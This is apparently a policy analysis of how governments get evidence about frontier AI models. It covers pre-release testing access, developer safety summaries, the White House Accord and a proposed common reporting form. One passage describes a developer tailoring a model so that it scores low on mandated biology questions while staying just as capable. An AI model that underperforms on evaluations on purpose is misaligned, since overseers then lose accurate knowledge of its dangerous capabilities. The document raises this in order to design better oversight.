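Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* offers arguments for secrecy that support withholding the review's findings, but not its threshold. The columnist argues that the review is mainly useful for giving the government a head start, and that the government would want to keep findings about cyberattack and defence private anyway. He also doubts that anyone can certify a model as safe.

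*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes publishing the thresholds and classifying the test methods. For decades, export controls have worked this way. They set a public limit, such as the length of an encryption key, so companies knew when the rules applied to them, while the government kept its methods secret. METR's example framework has a threshold that could serve as a public limit without revealing any test tasks. It applies to a model that succeeds half the time at offensive cyber challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours.

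Without a published threshold, a buyer can't tell what "completed federal review" means. The model may have fallen below the threshold, or it may have been far above it and the government had no power to object. Some smaller developers fear that customers will read the phrase as approval.

### Disputes over who may test

AISI has no legal right to test AI models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving AISI access beforehand, although US testers had it early. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access.

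Three weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That policy is hard to reconcile with de Zoete's statement that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, unless American authorities had finished testing the model first. AISI still had some access, as it was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October and its Zero Energy results include GPT-6.2 Astra.

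The EU had a similar problem earlier, in May. The Commission could not yet compel developers to give it access to their models, and it had met Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos Preview without getting access. OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that AISI was then the only European body to have tested Mythos directly. Anthropic later offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

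The Commission's new powers may not fully solve this. A Model Report is due when a company puts a model on the EU market. If the company offers the model only to selected American partners, the report may not be due at all, even though someone who stole or misused the model could attack a European hospital.

### What officials can conclude from the developer's account

When a government can't test a model, its officials have only the developer's summary to rely on. They can usually believe a summary that reports a dangerous capability, because admitting to one tends to bring the developer extra precautions and delay. But Virkkunen told dpa that some of the industry's more dramatic warnings could be part of its marketing. Officials can ask for evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's judgement, such as how many of the software flaws a model found have been confirmed by the software's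 makers.

A summary that reports no dangerous capability shows only that the developer's tests didn't find one. An official can check whether the tests suit the threat, whether the tested version is the one the decision concerns, and whether the result is plausible given earlier models' results. But the summary won't reveal whether the developer left out an unfavourable test, or whether other testers would have got a more worrying result, as AISI did with GPT-6 Astra.

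A briefing for a minister should state who made each finding. For Mythos 5.1, an accurate line in September would have been: "Anthropic judges that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to design a novel biological weapon. The UK did not test the model before release."

### From Mythos Preview to public decisions

Claude Mythos Preview is a good case for tracing how evidence affects policy because two kinds of result about it appeared in April 2026. AISI found that it was the first model to complete a long simulated attack on a company network. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. The table separates what officials are known to have done because of the model from what others have inferred.

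| Body | Action | Link to Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Four or five meetings with Anthropic by May | Documented: a spokesperson said the meetings were about the model |
| European Parliament | Members questioned whether EU rules could deal with such models | Documented: the debate was about Mythos and similar models |
| White House | Executive order of 2 June on testing and cyber defence | Inferred by journalists and lawyers |
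| European Commission | Action plan on cybersecurity and AI, presented on 7 July | Possible, but only the timing suggests it |

In the parliamentary debate, the director of the AI Office replied that the Commission would be able to request information and gain access to models from August, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. The questions about Mythos therefore tested powers that were already set out in law. The European Commission (2026) described its July plan as a way to strengthen cybersecurity with the EU's existing networks and laws.

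The June order is the most important of these decisions, and the case for linking it to Mythos is fairly strong. Tom's Hardware calls the link clear, and a law firm's article on Mondaq says Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber prompted the order. Jordamøn reports that Mythos alarmed national security officials and that the White House then considered mandatory testing, which Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared to drug approval. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places the order in a series on AI and cybersecurity, so Mythos may have hastened a policy that was already coming.

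It is less clear which result influenced the order. The order directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, with help for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. That fits Anthropic's report that the model finds software flaws better than it fits AISI's finding that the model can take over a simulated network. The federal government may therefore have acted mainly on a developer's account of its own model. That would make independent confirmation more valuable, though it would not be improper, since Anthropic had strong evidence and was warning of a danger.

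Officials could make decisions about AI models easier to trace by citing the evaluation result, the model version and the date. AISI's success count for Mythos Preview doubled when AISI tested a later version. Officials would then have had an obvious reason to review any decision that cited the first count, but not one that cited "recent advances in AI".

### The White House Accord

On 29 September the White House took a lighter approach. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI, joined a one-page Accord that commits them to four layers of control:

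- internal controls on models during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and unauthorised access to other systems
- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems
- an independent external auditor
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports of both.

The Accord has no formal means of enforcement, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out, though the president called it "morally binding". Under its terms, turning the commitments into law may make sense only "over time", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The four layers don't include a report to the government or the public, so an auditor could find a serious fault and the board committee could accept it without anyone having to tell an official.

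The companies met administration officials on 3 December and agreed on some dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies will form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a process for putting the controls in place by 31 December 2026. They will have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and aim for the board committees to have met by then. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there is a minimum standard to audit against.

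Other parts of the government have more power to get evidence. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects the agency to compel testimony and documents. If a company's public summary left out a result that its staff found alarming, such an investigation could reveal it long after the release.

### Whether every developer should use the same form

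An official who reads ten companies' summaries has to work out ten sets of definitions before comparing anything. The main argument for a mandatory common form is that it would remove most of this work. It would also expose gaps when a company left out a subject such as manipulation. A common form would help auditors too. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California has passed laws to validate AI auditors, but two auditors can reach different conclusions about the same company if nobody has defined a complete record.

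The first danger is that companies will tailor their models to the tests the form requires. A developer that wants to avoid restrictions has a reason to make its model score low. Suppose the form requires a particular set of 200 biology questions. A developer could remove only those topics from its training data, or train the model to refuse questions written in that style. The score would fall, but the model would remain just as useful on related topics. This would be much harder if a government tester kept the questions private.

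A common form could also expose sensitive findings to more people. The EU deals with this by giving the AI Office the full report in confidence, and a public version could use the same headings with less detail. But a regulator that holds every company's most alarming results, and perhaps has access to the models, is an attractive target for spies. When journalists asked the Commission in May how it would protect such access, its spokesperson promised to take the necessary precautions but didn't specify them.

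The most serious objection is that it may be too early to fix the form's contents. If a form drafted in 2023 had made AISI's biology questions compulsory, officials would have learned little from that row since early 2024, when the best models overtook human experts. The drafters of the Code's safety chapter suggested reviewing it regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. If the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, it would grow more than thirtyfold in the two years between reviews.

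Either industry or government could write the form. *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic want industry to lead on standards, alongside government oversight, because practice changes quickly. Companies know the tests best, but they would be writing the questions that they then have to answer. The signatories of the White House Accord also plan to "meet regularly to establish standards", and Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns. A standard written by government would avoid both problems but would probably take longer.

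These objections apply mainly to a form that prescribes tests. A form that prescribes questions would go out of date much more slowly, because the threat, the model version, the elicitation, the comparison group, the safeguards and the reasons for the verdict will matter whatever test a company uses. STREAM already shows how to ask about most of these for biology and chemistry. Each company could then choose its own tests, and CAISI or AISI could run one private test per threat on every model, replacing it once the best models had mastered it. Officials would get one result per threat that they could compare across companies, and enough detail to interpret the results of the companies' own tests.
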